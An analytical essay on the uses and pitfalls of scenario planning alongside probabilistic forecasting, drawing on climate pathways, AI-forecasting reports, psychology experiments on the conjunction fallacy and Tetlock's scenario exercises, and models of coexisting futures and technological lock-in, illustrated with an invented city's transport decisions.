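In one study of when and how fast to cut emissions, the chance of very large damage from climate change and the chance of a highly variable climate mattered most. One strategy was best for a wide range of beliefs about these two chances, so a government whose beliefs fell within that range could adopt it without settling on exact probabilities.

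The car park works the same way. The council should build it whether the car-heavy future has a probability of 55 or 75 per cent, so councillors who disagree about the number can still agree on the decision. But they do have to agree that it is above 40 per cent. The method works with much less precise estimates of probability than the older approach, which seems to me its main attraction.

Lempert and his co-authors acknowledge that analysts have to choose the models, the range of inputs and the policies to compare, and that leaving out an awkward future can make a policy look safer than it is. They admit that their approach is in many respects more subjective than estimating probabilities first. They also accept that estimating probabilities first is probably more useful where science can define the problem firmly, or where there is little chance to hedge against several dangers at once.

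### RCP8.5

Later climate scenarios had a similar problem. RCP8.5 is a greenhouse gas concentration pathway in which emissions keep rising steeply. Such a caricature is useful to climate modellers because a strong push on the climate makes the effects easy to see. But many researchers described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", which most readers would take to mean what happens if nobody does anything special. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to that label in 2020.

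The label turned a scenario into a forecast, at least of what would happen without new policies. Saying that scenarios aren't predictions is a weak defense of such a study, since a reader who believed the label would have been misled about what to expect.

Researchers have since tried to estimate how likely these pathways are. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios*, a preprint, compares five sets of probabilistic emissions projections, drawn from four models of the economy and energy use, with the emissions that would lead to each pathway. The results suggest that SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, is unlikely for the second half of the century. The estimate depends on the accuracy of models of the economy, which Lempert and colleagues distrusted, but it is still more informative than the label "business as usual".

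An unlikely pathway may still belong in a set, depending on who is using the set. *Global-Change Scenarios* distinguishes between people who have to adapt to climate change and people who can limit it. A port manager can't affect global emissions. If she thinks governments would react to very high emissions long before 2100, she can reasonably leave the highest pathways out of her plans. A government deciding whether to cut emissions can't leave them out for that reason, because it would be assuming that somebody makes the cuts, and might then conclude from the mild results that cuts are unnecessary.

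### AI scenarios with and without odds

Writers on the future of AI disagree in much the same way. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, takes a position close to that of the IPCC's scenario developers. He says that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but that fiction, expert studies, workshops and role-play can widen the range of futures people consider and give them a shared language for discussing which to aim for. He advises against reading expert surveys as calibrated predictions, because they report what experts believe now, and the experts could all be wrong in the same way.

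But Avin also warns that popular films and novels can fix people's attention on "extreme, implausible or misleading narratives", and he wants role-plays to be realistic. Following this advice means judging which stories are too unlikely to spend time on. Avin has to make that judgement even though he reasonably avoids giving numbers.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using forecasts of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to decide which scenarios to plan for, and worrying less about the exact odds. They define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. Large language models did most of the drafting, with researchers directing,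 checking and revising it, so the review is better as a guide to the debate than as an independent authority.

The comparison with defence is persuasive up to a point. A ministry can plan for a war it thinks unlikely, but it can't plan for every war that would be terrible, and it leaves out most of them because they are too improbable. Sarma and colleagues want scenarios to be plausible, consequential and demanding, and planners still have to judge how likely a scenario is to decide whether it is plausible.

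Their review also shows how much a forecast about AI depends on its wording. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, it was 2116. Different ways of asking about the same thing can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Because hardly any long-range forecasts have reached their target dates, nobody can check whose probabilities deserve trust. That gives some support to people who won't state probabilities, and just as much to people who want exact definitions and many short-range forecasts that can be checked.

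### A story that its authors grade

In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, tried to tell a single detailed story about the development of AI as accurately as they could. They also grade it as a forecast. Kokotajlo had tried something similar in 2021 with *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he anticipated, among other things, the importance of chatbots and of letting a model reason at length before it answers.

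Authors who do this can no longer shelter behind the disclaimer, but they give readers something to check. Grading a story is harder than grading a single forecast. A story graded as a whole will nearly always fail because every step has to come true, which is why Fleets had only an 11 per cent chance. Grading each step separately is more informative. If the author thought each of ten steps was 80 per cent likely, getting all ten right would suggest that the author had been too cautious, while getting only four right would suggest overconfidence or bad luck.

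Even then, the score depends on how somebody divides the story into steps. An author can improve it by adding events that were going to happen anyway. If the planners write that the city will still have traffic lights in 2035, they will be right, but they would have been right in Cars and Transit too, so this is no evidence for Fleets. If an event happens two years later than it does in the story, the grader can count it as a miss, or as a hit with the wrong speed. The authors should say in advance which it will be.

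Another objection to publishing a single story is that readers may judge the general claim by the particular plot. Someone who reads one account of an AI disaster can usually think of a step at which people would have stopped it, and may conclude that the danger is imaginary. But the probability of an ending is the sum of the probabilities of all the different stories that lead to it. A reader could correctly dismiss each of forty stories as unlikely because it has a probability of 1 per cent, yet if all forty end the same way, that ending has a probability of 40 per cent.

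Readers can also make the opposite error. They may find the one story convincing and forget the other endings. Experiments suggest that added detail can make a story seem more probable, when it should make it seem less probable. So an author who offers a story as a best guess should give a probability for its ending as well as defend the plot.

The Forecasting Research Institute separates estimating probabilities from writing scenarios, and asks panels of experts how likely named scenarios are. This is closer to what Schneider wanted. How informative the answers are depends on what exactly the experts think they are assigning probabilities to.

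### What a probability can attach to

The two sides disagree less than the quarrel suggests. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that opponents of probabilities don't deny that a simple scenario about one or two quantities can coherently have one. They object to assigning a probability to a complex story about how a society develops. One of their main arguments is that a probability has to refer to something definite, and the boundaries of such a story are unclear. If Fleets means "shared vehicles carry most trips and one operator dominates", for example, it is unclear whether a city with three operators counts.

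The report attaches the probability to what it calls a "thick slice" of futures rather than to the exact story. The slice contains every future that resembles this scenario more than any other in the set. The numbers in the story are then only illustrations. Annual growth of 4 per cent, for example, stands for any rate that people would call high.

| Claim about the city in 2045 | Can it have a useful probability? |
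|---|---|
| Fleets happens exactly as written | It has one, but so small that it doesn't help the council |
| The city resembles Fleets more than Cars or Transit | Yes, if the planners say how they will judge resemblance |
| Residents make fewer than 20 per cent of trips by private car | Yes, and anyone can check it by counting |
| Fleets is "equally sound" | No, until somebody says what this means |

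If nobody can draw the boundaries between scenarios clearly enough to give each a probability, the planners can still say that one is more likely than another. That would be enough for some decisions, but not for the car park, where the council has to know whether the probability is above or below 40 per cent.

Scenarios that overlap need more care. Suppose the planners think there is a 70 per cent chance that private cars will dominate in at least one large district, and a 60 per cent chance that shared fleets will dominate in at least one. The two add up to 130 per cent, and there is no mistake. Both can happen in the same city, and the figures imply a chance of at least 30 per cent that they do. Probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent only when the scenarios exclude each other and cover every possibility. (A 60 per cent chance that fleets take over also differs from fleets taking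 over 60 per cent of the city.)

Most sets of scenarios don't cover every possibility, so the planners need an extra entry for "none of these". Suppose they give Cars 30 per cent, Fleets 20 per cent, Transit 10 per cent, and everything else 40 per cent. If they drop the last entry and scale the others up to total 100 per cent, Cars rises to 50 per cent, Fleets to 33 and Transit to 17. Those probabilities are correct if we assume that one of the three stories comes true. A council that overlooked that assumption would build a car park it wouldn't have built had it known the probability of Cars was 30 per cent.

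## What scenarios do to people's judgement

The planners can tell the council that Fleets is not a prediction, but they can't control what the councillors believe after reading it. If the councillors used the story only as a tool for thought, they would get ideas from it about kerbs, fares and bus routes, but they would not think a takeover by shared vehicles more likely unless the story contained an argument they hadn't considered. Psychology experiments since the 1970s have shown that stories distort people's estimates of probability, but some also suggest that working with scenarios improves decisions.

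### Adding a cause

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, for a paper they published the next year. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations completely in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would break off relations. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every future that contains both events also contains the break. Yet the average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

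The same forecasters put the probability of a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 per cent. In a parallel study, 245 Canadian students estimated the probability of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent among those who read only about the flood and 3.1 per cent among those who read that an earthquake in California caused it. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy.

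The forecasters can be partly defended, because each saw only one version and so none contradicted themselves. Someone who hadn't thought of Poland might reasonably raise her estimate of a diplomatic break after seeing how it could happen. In that case the first group's estimate was too low, and the second group's may have been sensible. This doesn't help the author of a scenario much, since the estimate still depends on whether someone has described how the event could come about.

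People also make the error when they can see both versions. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58 per cent chose it. When the researchers changed the second option so that one man had had a heart attack and a different man was over 55, the error rate in a new group fell to 29 per cent. Much of the error therefore came from the link between age and heart attacks, not simply from the longer description.

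Adding a motive has a similar effect. Another 171 students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. Half were given the possibility that he had killed an employee, and the rest that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. In the first group, 23 per cent ranked the killing as likelier than drug addiction, compared with 50 per cent in the second. In this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to make an event seem likelier when it explains the event, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted.

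Scenario authors look for causes with these qualities. In Fleets, insurers raise the price of driving yourself, which most councillors wouldn't have thought of but would find easy to believe. A well-made story may therefore mislead people about probability more than a clumsy one.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are. A councillor asks herself whether people would sell their cars if insurance became that expensive, and answers "probably". She knows that insurers may not raise their prices that much, but when she judges how likely both events are, she starts from "probably" and doesn't lower her estimate enough.

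The two psychologists wanted people to keep using scenarios, which they thought could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. One reason was that a story makes an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. A reader of Fleets follows ten likely steps, but nobody writes a story for each of the many ways those steps could fail to happen.

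### Picturing an outcome

A scenario may not need a chain of causes to have this effect. In the first experiment in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. They tended to predict a win for the candidate they had imagined winning.

In earlier studies, people explained how a hypothetical event might come about, and researchers thought the causal connections made it seem more likely. Carroll wanted to show that ease of imagining could be enough, because people tend to judge an event as more probable if they can picture it easily. If he was right, planners who describe an ordinary morning in the Fleets of 2045 would make that future seem more likely even without explaining how the city got there.

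Other experimenters have found the same effect. In a later book chapter, Reynolds and co-authors list half a dozen such studies. In one, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The exercise also influenced whether they later complied with a request, so it affected their behaviour as well as their probability estimates.

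### Splitting the future into stories

Nearly all of these people considered a single outcome. Scenario planners might reply that they write several so that a reader who has imagined Cars, Fleets and Transit shouldn't favour any one of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested something close to this on political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise on the possible break-up of Canada, from around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic question, and these added up to 1.0, as they should. Tetlock then divided the question into many branches, which combined separatist election results, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. Their probabilities for the branches added up to 1.58 on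 average.

Suppose a councillor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that private cars will still carry most trips in 2045, which leaves 40 per cent for everything else. The planners then show her four stories about what might replace the car: shared fleets, rail and buses, bicycles, and a denser city where people mostly walk. She judges them one at a time and gives them 20, 15, 15 and 10 per cent, which brings her total to 120. If the planners scale her answers down to 100, private cars fall from 60 to 50 per cent, even though she has learned nothing new about the city. With six stories that added up to 90, private cars would fall to 40 per cent, the chance at which the council's car park would only break even.

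The probabilities people give to a set of scenarios can add up to more than 100 per cent, partly because each story comes with reasons to believe it, and people can accept those reasons without lowering the probability of the other futures. When the plots are vivid, Tetlock wrote, it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus" (quoted in Econlib, 2006). Small numbers may also play a part. With sixteen branches, a fair average is about 6 per cent each, so someone who thinks of 10 per cent as "unlikely" and gives it to every branch will reach a total of 160 per cent.

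The error was worst among the experts who were otherwise better forecasters. Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes had done better in his long study of forecasts, but in the Canadian exercise their probabilities added up to 2.09. They were willing to take each story seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed the ones that didn't fit their theory.

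Tetlock's experts could correct the total, but this didn't undo the effect. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs who had seen their mistake tended to go back to the probabilities they had held before the exercise, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had come up with during it. Collins reports that this lowered the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level. Econlib says the exercise made forecasts worse, but LeCompte describes the evidence for this as limited. LeCompte's summary is safer because the exercise covered only two topics, Canada and the Japanese economy.

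LeCompte adds that the effect was greater for stories about change than for stories in which things stay as they are. Most scenarios are about change. The city council should therefore expect Fleets and Transit to gain more from a set of detailed stories than Cars does. Tetlock also found that scenario exercises can help. Experts tend to remember their forecasts as closer to the truth than they were, and exercises about actual past conditions made those memories somewhat more accurate.

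Tetlock asked for a probability at every branch, which many scenario workshops never do. Participants in those workshops may leave with the same inflated beliefs, but without probabilities to add up, they can't discover the error from a total such as 158 per cent.

### One bias against another

Managers are often overconfident. When asked for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains next year's market share, they tend to give one that is too narrow. In 1993 Schoemaker published two experiments on whether scenarios widen such ranges, and two more on whether people's beliefs remain consistent with one another. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that Schoemaker's participants were MBA students who forecast strategic issues of their own choice, such as profit margins. The students gave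 wider ranges after using scenarios.

Schoemaker thought that scenario planning may work by using one set of biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. For example, a manager who is sure that her firm's market share will be between 18 and 22 per cent reads a detailed story in which it falls to 10. Because of its detail, the story seems likelier to her than it should, so she widens her range to between 12 and 24. If the first range was much too narrow, the second is probably better. But the two errors may not be the same size, and a manager whose first range was about right would end up with one that is too wide.

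On this account, scenarios help because people don't treat them purely as tools for thought. If the manager could set the story completely aside when she estimated market share, it wouldn't change her overconfidence.

Another experiment found the opposite effect on confidence. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast such things as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group that had read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Schoemaker had no control group, or because his students knew more about what they were forecasting. The second suggestion seems plausible. An MBA student who reads a scenario about profit margins may come to doubt views he already holds, whereas someone with no views about Chicago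 in fifty years may simply accept what the scenario describes.

Presenting opposite scenarios together can also exaggerate what people think each one implies. In two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, participants forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Some saw only that scenario, and others also saw its opposite. Those who saw both gave more extreme forecasts, higher for the best case and lower for the worst, even though the opposite scenario describes a different future and shouldn't affect the answer. A councillor who reads Cars alongside Fleets might likewise expect fewer private cars in Fleets than if she had read Fleets alone.

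People also judge an author by how far apart the scenarios are. In *The Role of Scenario Presentation in the Selection of Innovation Projects*, Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues (2019) studied teams that show best-case and worst-case cash flows when they pitch a project. When the two cases were close together, decision-makers had more confidence in the team's expertise and were more likely to choose a transformational project over one in the firm's core business. They apparently took the gap as a sign of how well the team could predict the result. A team could therefore win support by leaving out its worst case.

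### Better decisions

Experiments on decisions have produced more encouraging results. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias in 252 graduate management students. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. For example, a manager may approve a plan that saves 200 of 600 jobs but reject the same plan when she reads that it loses 400. Scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than the usual strategic planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated that quality themselves. People who have put effort into an elaborate exercise may well feel that they have decided better, whether or not they have.

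*Overcoming strategic persistence* used a more objective test, a business simulation game that players could win only by giving up a strategy that had stopped working. The paper found that analysing multiple scenarios helped players switch by making them believe in a new strategy, though the effect depended on how they had performed before. Switching was useful in the game because its designer had made the old strategy fail, but real managers aren't told when their present strategy has become the wrong one.

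Phadnis and colleagues tested practitioners on real decisions in three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which had to choose investments in roads, railways and ports to meet freight needs over the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners, and the agencies intended to use their advice.

Each expert first filled in an online questionnaire about which investments the agency should make. The researchers assigned each expert to one scenario at random, balancing the types of organisation in each group. The experts read their scenario before the workshop and spent the morning discussing it. Each expert divided 100 points, as poker chips, among the investments according to how useful each investment would be in that scenario, and vetoed up to three as wasteful. Then they answered the questionnaire again. In the afternoon,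 they heard about the other scenarios and answered it a third time.

The questionnaire always asked about the agency's actual decision, not about what to do if the scenario came true. Many experts still moved towards the investments that suited their scenario, though anyone who regarded it as one possibility among several had little reason to. At an ocean port where experts assessed 15 investments, 71 per cent of the judgements changed after the morning session. Of all changed judgements, 47 per cent became more favourable to the investment and 53 per cent less favourable. The more favourable share was 63 per cent where the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and the less favourable share was 69 per cent where the group had found it wasteful.

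The scenario may not be the only cause of the effect. The researchers used the groups' own votes to decide which investments were useful or wasteful, so a persuasive speaker in the morning could have influenced both the votes and the questionnaire answers. Still, the workshop provides the most direct evidence from professional planners that a scenario affects advice about the real future.

After seeing several scenarios, the experts changed their advice but were, on average, about as confident in the new advice as they had been in the old. At the port, average confidence was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent after it, even though about 70 per cent of individual judgements had changed. Confidence also showed no overall change in a similar workshop at a state transport department.

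At a federal agency, the researchers measured flexibility instead. They asked 27 experts to choose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, ranging from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for that type of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring the least flexible strategy fell from 65 per cent before the workshop to 50 per cent afterwards, while the share favouring the second most flexible rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

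The study had no control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice. A day's discussion with colleagues might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the test treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent when they came from only 27 people. Nobody yet knows whether the more flexible plans were better. Flexibility is valuable when the future is uncertain, but an agency that keeps its options open for too long may never build the railway.

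### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | What they worked with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Mostly professional forecasters | One outcome, with or without a cause | Higher probability with the cause |
| Carroll | Undergraduates | One imagined election result | Predictions moved towards it |
| Tetlock's Canadian exercise | Political experts | Many branches | Probabilities added up to 1.58 |
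| Schoemaker | MBA students | Several scenarios | Wider ranges |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology undergraduates | One or more scenarios | More confidence |
| Meissner and Wulf | Graduate management students | Scenario planning or traditional tools | Less framing bias, better self-rated decisions |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts | One scenario, then several | Advice followed the single scenario; more flexible choices after several |

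The number of stories explains only part of the difference. People given a single story lean towards it, and at the federal agency, experts who had considered several chose more flexible plans. But in Tetlock's exercise, the effects of many stories didn't cancel out, and the total probability people assigned rose.

Differences in what the researchers measured better explain why some found harm and others found benefits. Most of the harm appears in estimates of probability, where simple logic can expose an error, while most of the benefits appear in decisions, which seldom have a right answer to compare with. The same person can therefore show both. An executive who had never considered a port closure might give it a 10 per cent chance after reading a story about one, when 3 per cent would be fair. Her estimate is poor, but she may now arrange a second port, which she wouldn't have done without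 the story. If the second port is expensive, though, her overestimate could lead her to waste money.

Expertise doesn't protect people from the harm. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same kind of error as the students, and in Tetlock's exercises imagining a scenario affected experts more than people from outside the field. Certainty seems to protect them. In the port workshop, experts who had been completely certain of a judgement changed it only 37 per cent of the time after reading one scenario, about half the overall rate. But this also means the scenarios had least effect on the people whose overconfidence they might have corrected.

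The evidence for benefits is also thin. Phadnis and colleagues found only three experiments in the literature on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all of them with students. They also mention a field study that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but stronger firms may be more likely to do scenario planning. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, still describes the evidence that scenario planning counters biases as mixed.

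### Asking better questions

Tversky and Kahneman found that small changes in a question can prevent many conjunction errors. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, the error rate fell to 25 per cent, and it fell to 11 per cent when students also had to say how many of the 100 were over 55.

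The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later emphasized such results. He argued that many supposed biases disappear when questions are about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In the health survey, the error became much rarer but didn't disappear.

The planners could use the same technique by asking the councillors to imagine 100 cities like theirs and say how many will have shared vehicles carrying most trips by 2045. They could then ask in how many of the 100 this will happen because insurers have raised the price of driving. A councillor who sees both questions together can notice that the second group of cities lies inside the first. Someone who reads only the story, like the forecasters in Istanbul, has nothing to compare it with, so the planners should print the outcome on its own beside the story.

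Training may help too. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament trained people in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development, for less than an hour a year. There is limited evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases, and Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this training a rare exception. The scenario course taught forecasters to identify drivers, consider best and worst cases, and make sure the probabilities of all the options added up to 100 per cent. This last step guarded against the error Tetlock had found, and an ordinary scenario workshop may not include it.

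None of these experiments tested the effect of telling readers that a scenario is "not a prediction" or that scenarios may mix. The transport experts heard an introduction to scenario planning before they discussed their scenarios, and their advice still changed. But all of them heard it, so the workshops can't show whether their advice would have changed more without it.

Researchers could run a fairly simple test with four groups of councillors. One group would read the three stories alone, another the stories with the disclaimer, and a third the stories with a note that different districts might follow different scenarios. A control group would read nothing. All four would then estimate the chance that shared vehicles carry most trips across the city by 2045, and the chance that they do so in at least one district. If the disclaimer works, councillors who read it should give citywide estimates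 closer to the control group's than those who read the stories alone do. The district estimates would show whether the note makes people more willing to expect a mixture.

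## Several scenarios true at once

Each of the planners' scenarios describes the whole city. But in 2045, shared vehicles might carry most trips in the centre, trams might run full along two main roads, and nearly every household in the outer suburbs might still drive its own car. Each scenario would then be accurate for only part of the city.

Scenarios coexist when different ones hold at the same time in different places, sectors or groups. A hybrid, by contrast, is a single pattern that combines elements of several scenarios, such as households that own cars but rent them to the fleet operator during the day. Readers of a scenario grid can easily overlook coexistence because they naturally ask which cell the future will be in.

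### Four futures for the car

The consultancy Deloitte considered this possibility in a study of personal transport that uses data from 2014. Its grid, much like the planners', has one axis for whether a person or a computer drives the vehicle and another for whether people own vehicles or share them. Carmakers mostly expected gradual change that would leave their industry intact, while technology companies expected a tipping point, after which people would order driverless cars on demand. Deloitte concluded that change would be uneven around the world because different populations need different transport, so all four futures "may well exist simultaneously". It advised business leaders to prepare to operate in all four, with different customers in each, in as little as 5 to 15 years.

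The heading above that passage contains the stronger claim that the four futures "will coexist". In another text, Deloitte called coexistence the most likely outcome for perhaps the next 10 to 15 years. That is a forecast of a mixture, and it could hardly turn out wrong, because Deloitte didn't say how common each of the four futures had to be. A few hundred driverless taxis in one city would count as coexisting with private cars everywhere else. The forecast could be checked if Deloitte had said, for example, that each future would account for at least 5 per cent of the miles people travel by car.

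Several scenarios can last side by side because people face different costs and care about other things too. Otherwise, everyone would end up in the cheapest one. Deloitte estimated that driving your own car cost about 97 cents a mile, including the value of the driver's time, and that a shared driverless car might bring this down to 31 cents. It expected shared driverless fleets to start with urban commuters and spread to densely populated suburbs. A family on a remote farm might wait an hour for a shared car, and would have good reason to keep its own.

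### Place, sector, group and observer

Coexistence is easiest to picture when different scenarios hold in different places. Cass-Beggs, Markle and colleagues wrote three scenarios for 2035 for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and described them as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. One of them, Multitrack World, is itself about coexistence. Countries have formed separate clusters, each with its own digital infrastructure, and few firms work in more than one.

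Different scenarios can also hold in different sectors at the same time. In the invented city, plumbers may keep their vans to carry tools long after office workers give up their cars. PwC's *Workforce of the future*, which describes four possible worlds of work in 2030, reports that some sectors and individuals already show elements of two of them.

The same technology can have different effects in neighbouring institutions. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, suggest writing one set of scenarios for AI and another for the setting in which people use it, which can be as large as the world or as small as a single group. In their example, software that finds links between research in different disciplines might lead to new collaborations at a university that is already breaking down its departmental barriers, but be of little help at one that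 isn't.

Social groups are often harder to see in a scenario, because the author describes an average. Some scenarios in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) already contain a mixture, although the report doesn't say that its scenarios might coexist. In Stalled Progress, AI improves steadily while most workers lack the skills to use it. Firms and regions with expertise still gain while others become less competitive, producing a "bifurcated economy". A skilled worker in a successful firm might think she was living in the Co-Pilot Economy, a more cheerful scenario in which AI mostly helps people do their jobs. An average for the whole economy wouldn't describe her situation or that of a clerk who had lost his job.

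Scenarios can also coexist because observers describe the same world differently. Aaronson and Barak allowed for this when they wrote that one person's Futurama might be another's AI-Dystopia. Suppose that in 2045 fares are low, few people own a car, and one operator runs nearly all the vehicles. One resident calls this progress because she no longer pays for parking and repairs. Her neighbour calls it decline because he depends on a company he can't vote out. They agree on every number and differ only in how they describe events, so it would make no sense for the planners to give "progress" a probability of 50 per cent and wait for the traffic count to settle it.

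The planners should still check whether the two residents face the same facts, for example by measuring how long each waits for a vehicle. If she waits two minutes and he waits forty, their disagreement comes partly from where they live. In Multitrack World the two kinds of difference occur together. The clusters have different infrastructure, which is a difference in events, and they also have different ideas of what makes one policy better than another and how to measure it.

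### A 60 per cent chance or 60 per cent of trips

Once scenarios can coexist, "60 per cent Cars, 40 per cent Fleets" becomes ambiguous. It may mean a 60 per cent chance that the whole city will be Cars and a 40 per cent chance that it will be Fleets. Or it may mean that private cars will certainly carry 60 per cent of trips and shared vehicles the other 40.

Suppose somebody is thinking of opening a repair garage, which would gain 10 if private cars carry at least 70 per cent of trips and lose 10 otherwise.

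| What "60 per cent Cars" means | Share of trips by private car | Result for the garage |
|---|---|---|
| A 60 per cent chance that the whole city is Cars | Nearly all, or close to none | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2 on average |
| Cars certainly carry 60 per cent of trips | 60 per cent | −10 for certain |

The garage is a gamble with slightly favourable odds on the first reading, but on the second it is bound to fail, because 60 per cent is below the level it needs.

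The two readings give such different answers because the garage depends on a threshold. A toll company's profit might instead rise evenly with car traffic, from −10 if nobody drives to +10 if everybody does. It would earn 2 for certain if cars carried 60 per cent of trips, and 2 on average if Cars had a 60 per cent chance, though in that case it would end up near +10 or −10. When profit rises evenly like this, an owner who cares only about the average can ignore the ambiguity. Few investments are like that, since a tram line, a bus depot and a petrol station all need a minimum number of customers.

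The planners could avoid the problem by giving probabilities for shares. They might give a 30 per cent chance that cars carry at least 70 per cent of trips, a 50 per cent chance that they carry between 30 and 70 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that they carry less. The garage's average result is then 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10, or −4. This takes more work than giving one number per scenario, but it allows for both a mixture and doubt about what the mixture will be.

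Even a correct figure for the share of a city's trips made by private car can mislead somebody who invests in one part of the city. If half of all trips start in the suburbs, where 95 per cent are by car, and half start in the centre, where 25 per cent are, the citywide share is 60 per cent. A garage would do well if it served only the suburbs but close if it served only the centre.

### Whether a mixture lasts

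A mixture may be a lasting arrangement or just a stage on the way to something more uniform. Much depends on whether success feeds on itself. Call private cars A and shared vehicles B, leave trams out, and let x be A's share of trips. A simple equation for how the share changes is

x′ = x(1 − x) · a(2x − 1)

Here x′ is the yearly rate at which x changes. The term 2x − 1 is A's lead over B, so if A has 60 per cent and B has 40, the lead is 0.2. The number a determines whether a lead helps A or hurts it. The factor x(1 − x) slows the change when either side has very few users, because there are few people to copy or few left to convert.

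The share does not change when it is 0, one half or 1. If a is positive and A starts with 51 per cent, x rises, which increases A's lead and makes x rise further until A has everything. If A had started at 49 per cent, B would have won. An even split is therefore unstable. If a is negative, the leader loses share, so 51 per cent falls back towards 50 and 49 per cent rises towards it. The even split is then stable, and the two can coexist indefinitely.

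A real city would have both kinds of feedback. When more people ride in shared vehicles, the operator can run more of them, which shortens the wait and attracts more riders. This raises *a*. But as people give up their cars, parking gets easier for the remaining owners, so owning a car becomes more attractive again. This lowers *a*, and if the parking effect is stronger, *a* is negative.

An unstable mix can last a long time. When a is 0.2, a 60 per cent share grows by about one percentage point in the first year and takes about 19 years to reach 90 per cent. Starting from 51 per cent, it takes about 42 years. A council could watch cars and fleets share the streets for decades and conclude that the arrangement was permanent, even though one was slowly displacing the other.

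The equation is an illustration. Nobody has fitted it to a city, and its halfway point comes from assuming that neither side has any advantage except its size. If a is negative and private cars also have a fixed advantage, such as room for a pushchair, the stable mixture might be 70 to 30.

It also treats the city as a single pool in which every user affects every other. The history of railways shows why that matters. Puffert reports in *Path Dependence* that more than half of the world's railway routes have rails 1.435 metres apart. The engineer George Stephenson had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it, although engineers have usually favoured something broader. New railways nearly always copied the lines they connected to, so that trains could run straight through. Yet other widths survive as standards in some parts of the world. A railway gains much by matching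 its neighbour and very little by matching a line on another continent, so the same feedback that produces uniformity within a region allows variety between regions.

The city could settle in a similar way. If waiting times depend on how many riders live nearby, shared vehicles could take over the centre while private cars keep the suburbs. The city would then be a stable mixture of districts, each close to a pure scenario.

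### Lock-in

The best-known analysis of self-reinforcing success comes from economics. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it.

Puffert gives numbers for a simple version. Before anyone has adopted either technology, one type of buyer values A at 10 and B at 8, and the other type values A at 8 and B at 10. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everybody. Early buyers all choose their favourite. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its lead adds more than the 2 points by which some buyers prefer B. From then on everybody chooses A, which Arthur calls lock-in.

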